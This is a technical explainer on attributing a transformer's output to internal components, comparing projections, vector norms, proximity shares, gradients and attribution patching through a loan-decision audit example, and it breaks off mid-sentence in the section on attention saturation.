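# How to define a component's contribution when auditing a transformer's decisions

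## Components, scores and the meanings of contribution

Component attribution scores each internal part of a neural network by how much it contributed to one of the network's outputs. These parts can be single neurons, attention heads, whole layers or circuits, which are groups of parts that work together. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) discusses component attribution alongside two related tasks, attribution to input features (such as words or pixels) and attribution to training examples. In all three, a function takes an output and returns a score for each component, feature or training example.

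An auditor who wants to know why a language model turned down a loan can start by checking which inputs influenced the decision. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) did this for several language models and found that on US applications the Loan_ID field, which is only an identifier, influenced most decisions. Component attribution looks inside the model for the parts that turned that field, or the applicant's income, into a refusal. But "contributed" has several meanings, and they can give different numbers for the same part of the same model on the same prompt.

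### From a prompt to a decision

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. These vectors are then updated by a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron). At a given position, an attention head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, takes the weighted sum of the vectors there, and multiplies the result by learned matrices. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons.

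Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector they start from. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the name "residual stream" for this running total, and with it the habit of saying that components "read from" the stream and "write to" it. After the last layer, the vector at a given position is

z = embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs.

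An auditor can isolate what a single attention head added, so a head is a component in the full sense. This is not obvious from the original description of the transformer, which stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, and showed that the product equals a sum of separate vectors, one from each head.

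To turn z into a prediction, the model first normalizes it, dividing z by its overall scale σ (in the common RMSNorm version, the root mean square of its entries) and multiplying each entry by a learned gain. The unembedding matrix, which has one column per token in the vocabulary, then maps the result to one number per token, called its logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

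Multiplying by a matrix distributes over a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this to write the logits as a sum with one term for each head, each MLP and the embedding. The normalization makes this sum slightly inexact, because σ depends on all the components at once. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) freezes σ at its value in the actual run, which makes the sum exact for that run. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) does the same for the closely related LayerNorm. However, the terms then no longer give the exact effect of changing a component, because a change in the length of z also rescales every other term.

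Some newer models depart from the plain sum. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of large open-weight models whose residual stream is several times wider than usual. A learned matrix mixes the stream's parallel copies between layers. Most interpretability methods assume a single stream, as *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) points out. If the auditor freezes the mixing matrices at their values from the run, the final state is still a sum with one term per component. But each term has passed through all the later mixing matrices, so the vector that arrives at the end can differ from the one the component wrote. The difference may be small in practice. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) describes the mixing in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, as close to the identity.

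### The refusal as a number

Suppose a loan assistant has read an application and its next token is "deny" rather than "approve". An attribution explains a number, so the auditor has to turn this event into one, the target score. The usual choice is a difference of logits:

target score = logit("deny") − logit("approve").

The score is the "deny" logit minus the "approve" logit. A single logit has no absolute meaning, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the score were just the "deny" logit, a component that raised both logits equally would seem to matter, but the difference cancels such shifts. The difference is also the logarithm of the odds of "deny" against "approve", so a score of 0 means the two are equally likely, and a score of 6 means "deny" is about 400 times as likely. In terms of the stream, the score is the dot product of z with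 the answer direction, divided by σ. The answer direction for this decision is the fixed vector obtained by subtracting the "approve" column of the unembedding matrix from the "deny" column and applying the learned gain to each entry.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, used almost exactly this score on synthetic mortgage applications. They blocked every token except A for approval and B for denial, so the model could not phrase a refusal in an unexpected way. Their margin is the logit of A minus the logit of B, so it has the opposite sign. They examined the stream at the final token, where information from the whole application can collect. If an assistant writes out its reasoning first, a score at the final token covers only the last step, which takes that reasoning as input.

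### Three questions an auditor may mean

A head's contribution to a refusal can mean what the head wrote to the residual stream. The auditor measures the length of the vector the head added and how much of it lies along the answer direction. This requires no change to the model, and the measurements describe the run that took place.

A head's contribution can also mean how the score would change without the head. To measure this, the auditor runs the model again with something else in place of the head's output and compares the two scores. The result depends on how the auditor set up the second run, which did not occur in deployment.

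Or the auditor may want to know what share of the outcome to credit to the head. This means dividing a total, such as a score of 6, among the parts with nothing left over, which is closer to bookkeeping than to experiment. When two parts produce something only jointly, someone has to choose a rule for splitting it, because the model does not contain one.

An example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) separates the last two questions. Let the output be x₁ times x₂, with both equal to 1. Setting either factor to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each makes a difference of 1, and the two differences add up to twice the output. Shares, however, must add up to the output itself. Sarpong and Commey compute them by two standard methods, and both methods give each factor one half.

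In real models too, how much a component writes towards the output can differ from how much its removal matters. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that grade the answers of other models), compares two rankings of 64 components, the attention and MLP blocks of 32 layers. One ranks components by how much they write towards the grade, the other by how much the grade moves when their output is replaced. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 if the orders were identical, averaged −0.256 in one reward model and −0.027 in another. These averages rest on only three pairs of answers per model, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern is clear enough. Late MLPs wrote a great deal towards the grade but hardly changed it when replaced, while the early layers that changed it most when replaced had unremarkable scores for writing.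 Early components can affect the grade through all the components after them. Replacing late MLPs may have little effect because they write much the same thing whichever answer the model is grading.

Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attributions as causal effects, since most methods for input features become causal only under assumptions about the data that few studies state. Causal questions are easier to answer inside a network because, as McGrath and colleagues observe, the researcher knows the whole causal model, including every parameter, and can intervene on it at will. Once the auditor specifies the intervention, the causal question has an exact answer. This does not make it any easier to divide credit among components. McGrath and colleagues found that later layers sometimes make up for one that the researcher has removed. They asked whether the responsible component is the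 one that acted in the intact network or the ones that would have compensated for its removal, and left the question open.

### What an answer has to fix

Whichever question the auditor is asking, the measured contribution depends on four choices: the target score, the unit, the reference, and what is allowed to respond to the change. Sarpong and Commey give a longer list for input attributions, which includes the path between reference and input, and conclude that all such methods rely on assumptions.

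The unit is the size of the parts. McGrath and colleagues used whole layers because nobody had settled how to group neurons into meaningful pieces, and they conceded that layers were probably too coarse. The choice of unit matters less for measures that add up across parts. What a layer's attention writes along the answer direction, for example, is the sum of what its heads write along it. But the length of the layer's output is not the sum of the heads' lengths, since two heads may write opposite vectors, and the effect of removing a layer need not be the sum of the effects of removing its heads one by one. A fine unit can also fail to isolate what the auditor cares about. Tripathy and Buckmann used a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features) to try to trace racial differences in their model's internal states to particular features,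 but did not succeed.

The reference is the state with which the auditor compares the component. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that people who blame a cause always have its absence in mind, and that an attribution needs a baseline to represent that absence. For a component, the usual candidates are a vector of zeros, its average output over many prompts, and its output on another prompt, such as the same application with a higher income. Measuring what a component wrote also involves an implicit reference, which is a component that wrote nothing.

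In the example of x₁ times x₂, two different splits of the credit are both valid. With both references at 0, each input gets half. Sarpong and Commey then move the reference for x₁ to 1, its actual value, and x₂ gets all the credit because it is the only input that still differs from its reference. The model and its output are the same in both cases.

Chen and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Components in its first layer received high credit on every prompt, whether or not the prompt contained the task under study, much as a constant term would. They could see this only by comparing the scores with those on matched prompts that lacked the task. In the loan assistant, such a component could get a large score in every refusal without having anything to do with this applicant.

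When the reference is another prompt, the auditor must also choose whether to put the component's output from the reference run into the run that ended in "deny", or the reverse. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked attention heads both ways. When the two prompts differed by one word, singular against plural, the two rankings in GPT-2 small were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object, the correlation was 0.919 if the second prompt only swapped the names and 0.509 if it differed more. In GPT-2 medium, with the larger difference between prompts, it fell to 0.15. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the gap between the rankings to interaction, meaning that a head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

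The last choice, what may respond, separates direct from total effect. To find a direct effect, the auditor alters one component and keeps every other component at the output it had in the original run. Only the route straight down the residual stream stays open. With σ frozen as well, the change in the score is simply

(new output − old output) · answer direction / σ.

To find a total effect, the auditor alters the component and lets all later components recompute their outputs from the altered stream. A head that writes nothing along the answer direction can still have a large total effect if later heads use its output. Components at earlier positions, such as where the application states the income, have no direct effect, because only an attention head can carry their output to the final token.

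*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that projecting a vector onto the vocabulary measures its direct effect, and that the indirect part requires intervention. The two kinds of effect agree if no later component depends on the one that the auditor alters. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) takes the gap between them, for a head whose output has been replaced, as its measure of self-repair. (In the work of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, as in much of the causal literature, "total effect" means the effect of switching the entire prompt, which is a different quantity.)

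### One decision or many

A refused applicant wants an explanation of one decision, while a bank's risk department is more likely to care about what drives refusals across thousands of applications. A component can matter for one purpose and not the other. For example, a head that adds 3 to the score on every application contributes 3 to each refusal, measured against a reference of zero, but doesn't help explain why some applicants fail and others pass. A head that adds 3 on half the applications and subtracts 3 on the rest has an average contribution of zero, but may account for much of the variation in scores.

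The mortgage study by Tripathy and Buckmann measures an internal difference averaged over a population. They built 1,500 pairs of applications that were identical except for names associated with Black or White applicants, and averaged the difference in the residual stream over all pairs. Approval rates and margins showed no gap between the groups, but the average internal difference grew from layer to layer up to the second-to-last. When they added a magnified copy of it back into the middle layers, it reversed nearly all decisions in one direction and few in the other. So the components' outputs can contain a difference that is capable of changing decisions but produces no gap in the outcomes.

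Moving from one input to a population can also change the target score. Sarpong and Commey describe SAGE, a method that divides a model's predictive performance over a whole data set instead of its output on one input. A component's share of accuracy measures something different from its share of a particular refusal, even when the same rule is used to divide both scores.

### Six axioms

Researchers often compare definitions by the conditions they satisfy. Six conditions recur, here in terms of components:

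- Completeness: the contributions sum to the quantity under explanation, usually the score minus the score at the reference.
- Null player: a component that never changes the value of any set of components it joins receives zero.
- Symmetry: two components that are interchangeable in every such set receive equal contributions.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two scores, each component's contribution to it is the sum of its contributions to the two.
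- Sensitivity: if the actual state and the reference differ in one component only, and the scores differ, that component receives something other than zero.
- Implementation invariance: two models that compute the same function receive the same contributions.

The first four come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players. His own list was shorter because, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry gives it, one axiom covers both completeness and null player. Under that axiom, if only the members of some group affect the result, they share all of it. Sensitivity and implementation invariance come from Sundararajan and colleagues, who also point out that completeness implies sensitivity, since a feature that is the only difference must receive the whole total.

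Implementation invariance is hard to apply to components. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies the axiom on the grounds that attributions to inputs should not carry information about architecture. But a component is part of the architecture, and two networks that compute the same function may have no components in common. The axiom makes sense for components only if the auditor treats their outputs as the inputs and applies it to the function that maps those outputs to the score.

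### A toy model

A model with three components is enough to make the definitions disagree. Let A, B and C each be on (1) or off (0), with a, b and c for their states, and let the target score for "deny" over "approve" be

score = 4(a + b) + 2c.

For the application under audit, A and C are both on. B is a backup that comes after A and does the same job only when A is off, so b = 1 − a. Here b is 0, and the score is 4(1 + 0) + 2 = 6.

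A component that is off writes a vector of zeros. When A is on, it writes a vector of length 4 that points along the answer direction. When C is on, it writes a vector of length 5 whose projection onto the answer direction is 2. The rest of C's output is perpendicular to that direction and doesn't affect this score. There is no constant term, and the scale σ stays at 1, so normalization has no effect.

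The formula and the backup rule are separate facts about the model, and an auditor who alters A has to decide whether to apply both. The comparison gives A's direct effect if b is held at 0, and its total effect if b is free to follow its rule. McGrath and colleagues used a similar but smaller example, in which one term stays at zero while another contributes its value, and supplies that value when the other term does not. In real models, backups are partial and noisy, and components are not simply on or off.

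## Measuring what a component writes with projections and norms

An auditor can measure what a component wrote by how far its vector extends along the answer direction (the projection) or by how long the vector is (the norm). Both measures need only one run of the model, but they can rank the same components in opposite orders.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution is the projection of a component's output onto the answer direction, and it takes only a little algebra. Let c₁, c₂, …, cₙ be the vectors that the embedding, the heads and the MLPs added at the final token, so that

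z = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

The score is the dot product of z with the answer direction, written u here, divided by the scale σ:

score = (z · u) / σ.

Now substitute the sum for z. A dot product distributes over a sum, so

score = (c₁ · u)/σ + (c₂ · u)/σ + … + (cₙ · u)/σ.

Each term is one component's direct logit attribution. The terms add up to the score exactly because σ is the number the model computed in this run. Models with LayerNorm also subtract the mean of z's entries and add a learned constant vector. Subtracting the mean is linear, so the auditor can do it to each component separately. The constant, like the bias terms inside the layers, becomes an extra term that belongs to no component.

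In the toy model σ is 1, so the projections are 4 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, and they sum to the score of 6. B's projection is 0 because it wrote nothing in this run, even though it would have written 4 if A had been off.

If the target is a single logit, the usual fix is to first subtract the average column of the unembedding matrix from the token's column. Chen and colleagues and *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) both do this. The projection then measures how much a component raises the chosen token's logit relative to the average logit, so raising every logit equally doesn't count.

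A head's projection can be split further, into one term per token, because the head's output is a weighted sum over positions in the prompt. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used this split on prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the model Pythia-2.8b. Some heads' contributions came from the subject, and others' came from the words "in the country of". A third group of heads had looked like single units but combined separate contributions from both. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums the same terms over spans of the prompt. In the loan assistant, this would show how much of a head's push towards "deny" came through the income field and how much through the bank's instructions. Chughtai and colleagues caution that the split can mislead in long prompts, since earlier layers may already have moved information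 from one token to another.

The choice of answer direction also limits what the method can find. Some of the heads in their study promoted many country names at once. Such a head helps make the answer a country, but its effect would largely cancel in a score that compares Italy with Spain. Similarly, a component that makes the assistant announce a decision at all scores almost zero on "deny" minus "approve".

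The term "direct logit attribution" does not always refer to this calculation. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) uses it to mean patching a component out and measuring how the logit changes, which is an ablation. An auditor who finds the term in a report should check which of the two it refers to.

### What freezing the scale leaves out

The terms are exact as a description of the run, but they are not exact direct effects, because σ depends on every component. If the auditor subtracts c from the final state and lets the model compute a new scale σ′, the direct effect is

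(z · u)/σ − ((z − c) · u)/σ′.

Suppose the score is 6, a head's term is 1, and removing the head shrinks the scale by a tenth. The remaining 5 becomes 5/0.9, or about 5.6, so the score falls by about 0.4 rather than 1. Removing a head with a projection of 0 but the same effect on the scale would raise the score from 6 to about 6.7.

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) lists several studies that freeze the scale anyway, and the error can be large. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) computed both quantities for every attention head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 text sequences. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the direct effect. They then briefly retrained the model to divide by a constant, and the gap fell to zero, as the algebra requires. They measured effects on the logit of the correct next token.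 For an audit score based on the difference between two logits, the percentage could well be lower, because any error common to both logits cancels.

Some components affect the output almost entirely by changing the normalization scale. Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 medium, which have large output weights but shift all logits about equally, so their projection onto any logit difference is close to zero. Fixing each neuron at its average activation worsened the original model's predictions but made no difference in the version without normalization. In the loan assistant, such a neuron could not turn an approval into a refusal through the final normalization, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the score's sign. It could make the refusal more or less confident, and direct logit attribution would miss this.

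### Large contributions that cancel

The terms can be positive or negative, so a modest total can be left over after much larger sums cancel. Oskin trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and broke each of 115 predictions into contributions from 46,080 components, each a single neuron or channel of an attention head. The terms opposing the predicted token added up to a median of 20 times the net total. Across 18 models, the median was seven times.

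Any percentage depends on the denominator. For the typical prediction, adding terms from the largest down takes 53 components to reach 90% of the net total but 23,971 to reach 90% of the sum of absolute values. Oskin argues for the smaller number, arguing that the opposing terms come from maintaining the residual stream and do not form a rival circuit. That may be right, but 53 is still an arbitrary cutoff. If the opposing terms come to 20 times the net, the supporting terms must come to 21 times the net. The running total therefore passes 100% of the net soon after the fifty-third component and climbs to roughly 2,100% before the negative terms bring it back down. An auditor who writes that a head "supplied 10% of the refusal" should at least also give the figure in logits.

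### From attention weights to vector lengths

Much early work on transformers judged importance by attention weights alone. The output of a head at one position is

α₁f(x₁) + α₂f(x₂) + …,

where αⱼ is the weight on token j and f(xⱼ) is that token's vector after the head's learned matrices. The weight is only one of two factors. If f(xⱼ) is close to zero, token j adds almost nothing even with a weight of 0.9.

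Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, ‖αⱼf(xⱼ)‖. They applied it to BERT, a 2018 language model whose heads put very large weights on the marker that separates two passages. Earlier researchers were puzzled that changing these weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. The lengths explain this result. For the separator, the rank correlation between αⱼ and the length of f(xⱼ) was −0.69, so large weights tended to multiply short vectors and the product stayed small.

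Kobayashi and colleagues also tested both measures against reference word alignments, using a German-to-English translation model. They matched each English word to the source word with the largest attention weight, or to the one with the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%, so length improves on the weights but doesn't make every layer's heads informative.

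Attention weights can also mislead in later models. In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues divided each head's credit among tokens in two ways. Using the weights alone, they ranked the first position in the prompt as the most important token on 32% of prompts about which of two people receives an object, though that position contributes almost nothing to what heads write. When they projected each weighted vector onto the head's output, it never ranked highest.

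A head's attention weights also leave out the rest of the layer, which is why *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) calls them unfaithful to the model's decisions. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) extended the length measure to the residual connection, the path that carries a token's own vector past the attention heads. In the models it examined, considerably less than half of the mixture came from other tokens, and the rest came from the token's own vector.

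The norm-based measure for a whole component is the length of the total vector it added, ‖c‖. In the toy model, this gives 4 for A, 0 for B and 5 for C. Length ranks C first, while projection ranked A above C, because most of C's vector points in a direction that doesn't affect the model's score.

Real components often write in directions unrelated to the question. Chughtai and colleagues found heads that wrote "basketball" when the prompt mentioned Michael Jordan, even if the requested answer was a country. Oskin estimates that three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the state it received, whatever the model is about to predict. Measuring length also ignores cancellation, so two heads that write long, exactly opposite vectors both score highly even though together they leave the stream unchanged.

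In one experiment, Oskin compared ranking components by signed projection with ranking them by activation size. For each ranking, Oskin removed the top 64 components and divided the fall in the predicted token's logit by the average change in all other logits. The ratio was 5.5 for signed projection and 2.7 for activation size. Removing components with large activations disturbs the whole distribution, so ranking by size selects components that matter to the model in general but are less specific to the answer under audit.

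### Proximity and Information Flow Routes

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, raised two objections to length. It ignores direction, and because it squares every entry, a few coordinates with abnormally large values can dominate it. Their method, ALTI, asks instead how close each vector comes to the sum it helps to form. If y is the sum and c one of its terms, then

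proximity(c, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖c − y‖₁, 0),

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. Dividing by the total proximity of all terms turns this into a share. Entry by entry, c gains when it has the same sign as y and loses when it has the opposite sign, and it gains less once it overshoots y. A vector that mostly opposes the sum gets zero, however much it changed the result.

In the toy model, if the answer direction is one coordinate axis and the rest of C's vector lies along another, A is (4, 0), C is about (2, 4.6) and their sum is (6, 4.6). A's proximity is 4 and C's is 6.6, so C still comes first with 62%, A gets 38% and B gets nothing. Proximity takes direction into account, but it uses the direction of the whole final state rather than that of the answer.

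Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, used this score to trace a prediction back through the network. Their algorithm starts at the final state and computes each incoming vector's share of that state. It keeps the vectors whose share exceeds a threshold, such as 3%, and repeats the procedure at the earlier states they came from. This requires only one run of the model and took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 prompts, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching.

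The routes recovered most of the heads that patching had identified in GPT-2 small for the task with two people and an object. They also included several heads that patching had not identified, which appeared on nearly every prompt. These extra heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for contrast prompts without the task. This makes sense because a head can be necessary for processing any sentence without being specific to the task. But a loan auditor who looks at a single refusal would see both kinds of head mixed together.

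The shares also depend on how the model is divided into components. MLPs generally scored higher than attention heads, which Ferrando and Voita attribute to having split attention into many heads while leaving each MLP whole. Because the calculation does not use the target score, it cannot separate support for "deny" from support for "approve". Chen and colleagues ran their own version of the method on prompts with three different names. The last of the three names received 7.2% of the credit when they asked why the model might predict that name, and also 7.2% when they asked about a different one.

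### Which axioms hold

With the component outputs as the inputs, the scale frozen and a reference of zero, the three measures compare as follows.

| Axiom | Projection | Length | Proximity share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes | No | No: sums to 1, not to the score |
| Null player | Yes | No | No |
| Symmetry | Yes | No | No |
| Additivity | Yes | No | No |
| Sensitivity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
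| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Projection meets all six because the score is linear in the component outputs. Length fails completeness in the toy model, where the lengths 4, 0 and 5 sum to 9 rather than to the score. It fails null player because a vector perpendicular to the answer direction never affects the score but still has a length. It fails symmetry because two components with equal projections can have different lengths. It fails additivity because a component has the same length for every target score, whereas its contribution to a sum of two scores must equal the sum of its contributions to each. Proximity shares fail null player, symmetry and additivity for the same reasons. Length and proximity shares both easily satisfy sensitivity, because any vector that changes the score has a length above zero, and implementation invariance, because neither calculation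 depends on how the model turns the vectors into a score.

Projection, length and proximity do not depend on the order in which components are added. With the other outputs held fixed, adding a component changes the score by its projection, regardless of which components are already present. Length depends only on the component's own vector, and proximity compares that vector with the sum of all the components' vectors.

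### When later components erase a write

Meeting six axioms does not protect projection from a different problem. It treats every vector as if it stayed in the stream until the end, but a later component can read that vector and write its negative. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers. To measure how much of a vector b is present in another vector a, they used the projection ratio

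(a · b) / ‖b‖²,

which is 1 if a contains all of b, 0 if it contains none, and −1 if it contains b's exact negative.

Janiak and colleagues followed the output of one head in the first layer, L0H2 (layers and heads count from zero). Its ratio in the residual stream stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of L0H2's output. To check that these six heads were responding to L0H2's output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted it from the input those heads use to form their own outputs. The ratio then stayed at 0.91.

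Direct logit attribution lists the writer and the erasers as separate entries. Over many predictions, L0H2's credit and the erasing heads' credit had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasers cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average. The entries still sum to the correct total, so a completeness check doesn't reveal the problem. A reader of the list would see one head strongly raising the answer's logit and several lowering it, when much of this is the erasers removing what L0H2 wrote.

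Janiak and colleagues then built prompts that exploit the effect. One ends "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly continues with "bottom". L0H2 got substantial credit for preferring "bottom" to "top". It got about the same credit when the researchers fed it 300 unrelated texts instead, while the credit of other high-scoring heads changed sharply. L0H2 happens to write in a direction that favours "bottom", whatever the prompt is about.

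This evidence comes from one head in one small model, but a later result supports it. When Oskin installed new writes in a twelve-layer model, those placed before the second layer kept about a tenth of their direction by the end of the model, while those in the last third kept up to eight tenths. So an early component's projection is a poor guide to how much of its output survives.

### Checking the scores against ablation

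The usual check on a projection is ablation, which replaces a component's output and measures the change in the score. Even good projections predict this change only roughly. When Oskin removed the components with the largest contributions, the predicted token's logit fell by 42 to 50% of the sum of their projections, because the remaining components changed their outputs in response.

UNPACK, published by Chen and colleagues in May 2026, starts from the projections and tries to pass each component's credit back to the earlier components that fed it. To keep every step linear, it freezes the attention weights, the neurons' activations and σ at their values in the run. It also computes an interaction score, which measures how strongly one component drives a later one. If the later component is an MLP, the score is the length of the earlier component's vector after multiplication by the MLP's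 first matrix. If it is an attention head, the score is how much the earlier component makes the head's raw attention scores vary across tokens.

Chen and colleagues tested the interaction scores on five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They subtracted a component's output from the input of all later heads, or of all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between score and damage averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs, depending on the model. These are strong results for a norm-based measure, though they are based on only five components per layer, chosen to cover a wide range of scores. The test measures a component's influence on later parts of the model across general text, so it does not validate the credit that UNPACK assigns for a particular answer.

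That credit also goes to the constant writers in the first layer of GPT-2 small. One of them accounted for 10.8% of the credit into a key group of later heads on the task with two people, and 14.7% on matched prompts in which no name repeats. The share of a fourth-layer head that detects repeated names fell from 4.4% to 0.2%. Variance-based measures give no credit to a truly constant contribution. Chen and colleagues had no suitable matched prompts for a second task, which asks for a year later than a given one, so they could not distinguish constant writers this way.

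If projection captures direction and proximity captures a vector's share of the state, multiplying them might seem to give the best of both. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) did this for a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are inputs designed to hijack a language model. Their influence score for an attention head is

projection onto the class difference × the head's proximity share within its layer × the layer's share among all layers.

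The product does not satisfy completeness. If A and C were in the same layer of the toy model, they would score about 1.5 and 1.2, which add up to less than half of the 6 in the score. The classifier is also derived from BERT, whose layers normalize after each addition, and Chen and colleagues point out that such models need a different decomposition. Bouger and colleagues leave normalization out, arguing that it affects all contributions to the same example similarly.

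Bouger and colleagues tested the score by disabling the six top-ranked heads and measuring F1, a summary of detection accuracy that was about 0.91 for the intact classifier. For the heads most associated with correctly detected attacks, F1 fell by 0.014 with the combined score, 0.009 with projection alone and 0.007 with proximity alone. For the heads most associated with correctly cleared inputs, projection alone did best, with a drop of 0.015 against 0.009 for each of the others. The combined score therefore did better in one comparison and worse in the other, and all the drops were small. The researchers suspect that other parts of the network compensated for the disabled heads. The experiment did not disable six random heads for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of even these small drops reflects a good ranking.

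## Gradients and integrated gradients

A projection measures only a component's direct effect on the score, while the gradient also includes its effects through later components. But the gradient is a local rate of change, so it predicts the effect of a very small change to the component and can be badly wrong about a large one, such as removing the component.

### Gradient times activation

If c is a component's output, the gradient of the score with respect to c is a vector g. Each entry of g gives the change in the score per unit change in the corresponding entry of c, so a small change d in c changes the score by about d · g. Backpropagation computes g for every component in one backward pass. It starts at the score and works back towards the embeddings, multiplying the rates of change along each path and adding up the products.

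To turn this rate into a contribution, the auditor multiplies it by the component's distance from its reference r:

contribution = (c − r) · g.

When the reference is zero, this is gradient times activation. Sundararajan and colleagues describe the version for input features as the natural extension of practitioners' habit of multiplying each coefficient in a linear model by its feature's value.

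The last MLP affects the score only directly. If σ is frozen, the score's gradient with respect to that MLP's output is u/σ, so gradient times activation equals direct logit attribution. The gradient for an earlier head has extra terms for the later heads and MLPs that read the head's output. A head that processes the income field can therefore receive credit even if it writes nothing at the final token.

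In the toy model, where the score is 4(a + b) + 2c, the gradient with respect to a is 4 if the auditor holds b fixed. If the auditor lets b respond, b falls by as much as a rises, and the gradient is 4 − 4 = 0. Since a is 1, A's gradient times activation is also 4 or 0. Ordinary backpropagation gives 0 because it includes every path, even the one through the backup, B. To get 4, the auditor has to block the gradient at B. C gets 2 either way, and B gets 0 because its activation is 0.

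Contributions computed as gradient times activation need not sum to the score. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example based on attention. An attention head compares a query from the position that reads with a key from each position it could read, and both are computed from the residual stream. Suppose the stream is a single number, X = 3, with query 4X = 12 and key 5X = 15. Their product is 180, and setting X to 0 reduces it to 0. The gradient with respect to X is 4 · 15 + 12 · 5 = 120, so gradient times activation is 120 · 3 = 360, which counts the product once for the query and again for the key.

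### Attribution patching

Patching replaces a component's output with its output from another prompt, and normally requires a new run of the model for each component. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all these effects at once. Let c be the output in the run that the auditor wants to alter, c′ the output on the other prompt, and g the gradient in the first run. The estimate is

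change in score ≈ (c′ − c) · g.

The gradient estimate takes two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model, one per prompt) and one backward pass. The backward pass needs about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, or roughly 30,000 times as much compute.

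The estimates add up within a layer. For instance, the attribution of a layer's attention is the sum of its heads' attributions. But they don't add up across layers, because the gradient of a head in layer 7 already includes its influence through the heads in layer 8.

Nanda found the approximation decent for small pieces such as head outputs but bad for the whole residual stream. Normalization alone can cause errors for the residual stream. In a model with RMSNorm, doubling the final state z also doubles σ and leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient in the direction of z is zero. The estimated effect of setting all of z to zero is therefore 0, whether the score is 6 or 60. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) relay Nanda's advice to treat σ as fixed when patching large pieces.

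### Saturation

Gradients fail most simply where a function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. Moving x from a reference of 0 to an input of 2 changes the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so x gets no credit, which violates the sensitivity axiom.

Attention weights saturate in much the same way. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the first token's raw attention score is 6 higher than the second's. The softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.9975. If patching the query reduces the gap to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a change of −0.4975. The slope of the softmax at the starting point is only about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the change is −6 × 0.0025, or about −0.015, roughly a thirtieth of the true change.

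The result also depends on which run the auditor alters. If the auditor starts from the run with a gap of 0, the slope is 0.25 and the predicted change is +1.5. This is about three times the actual change, and impossible for a weight that can't exceed 1.

Kramár and colleagues found that saturation was a common source of false negatives, meaning important components with small estimates. They ranked components of Pythia-12B by estimated and by true effect. Many of the pronounced misses were queries and keys that changed the attention weights a great deal when patched. Their fix computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from there on. For a query this gives

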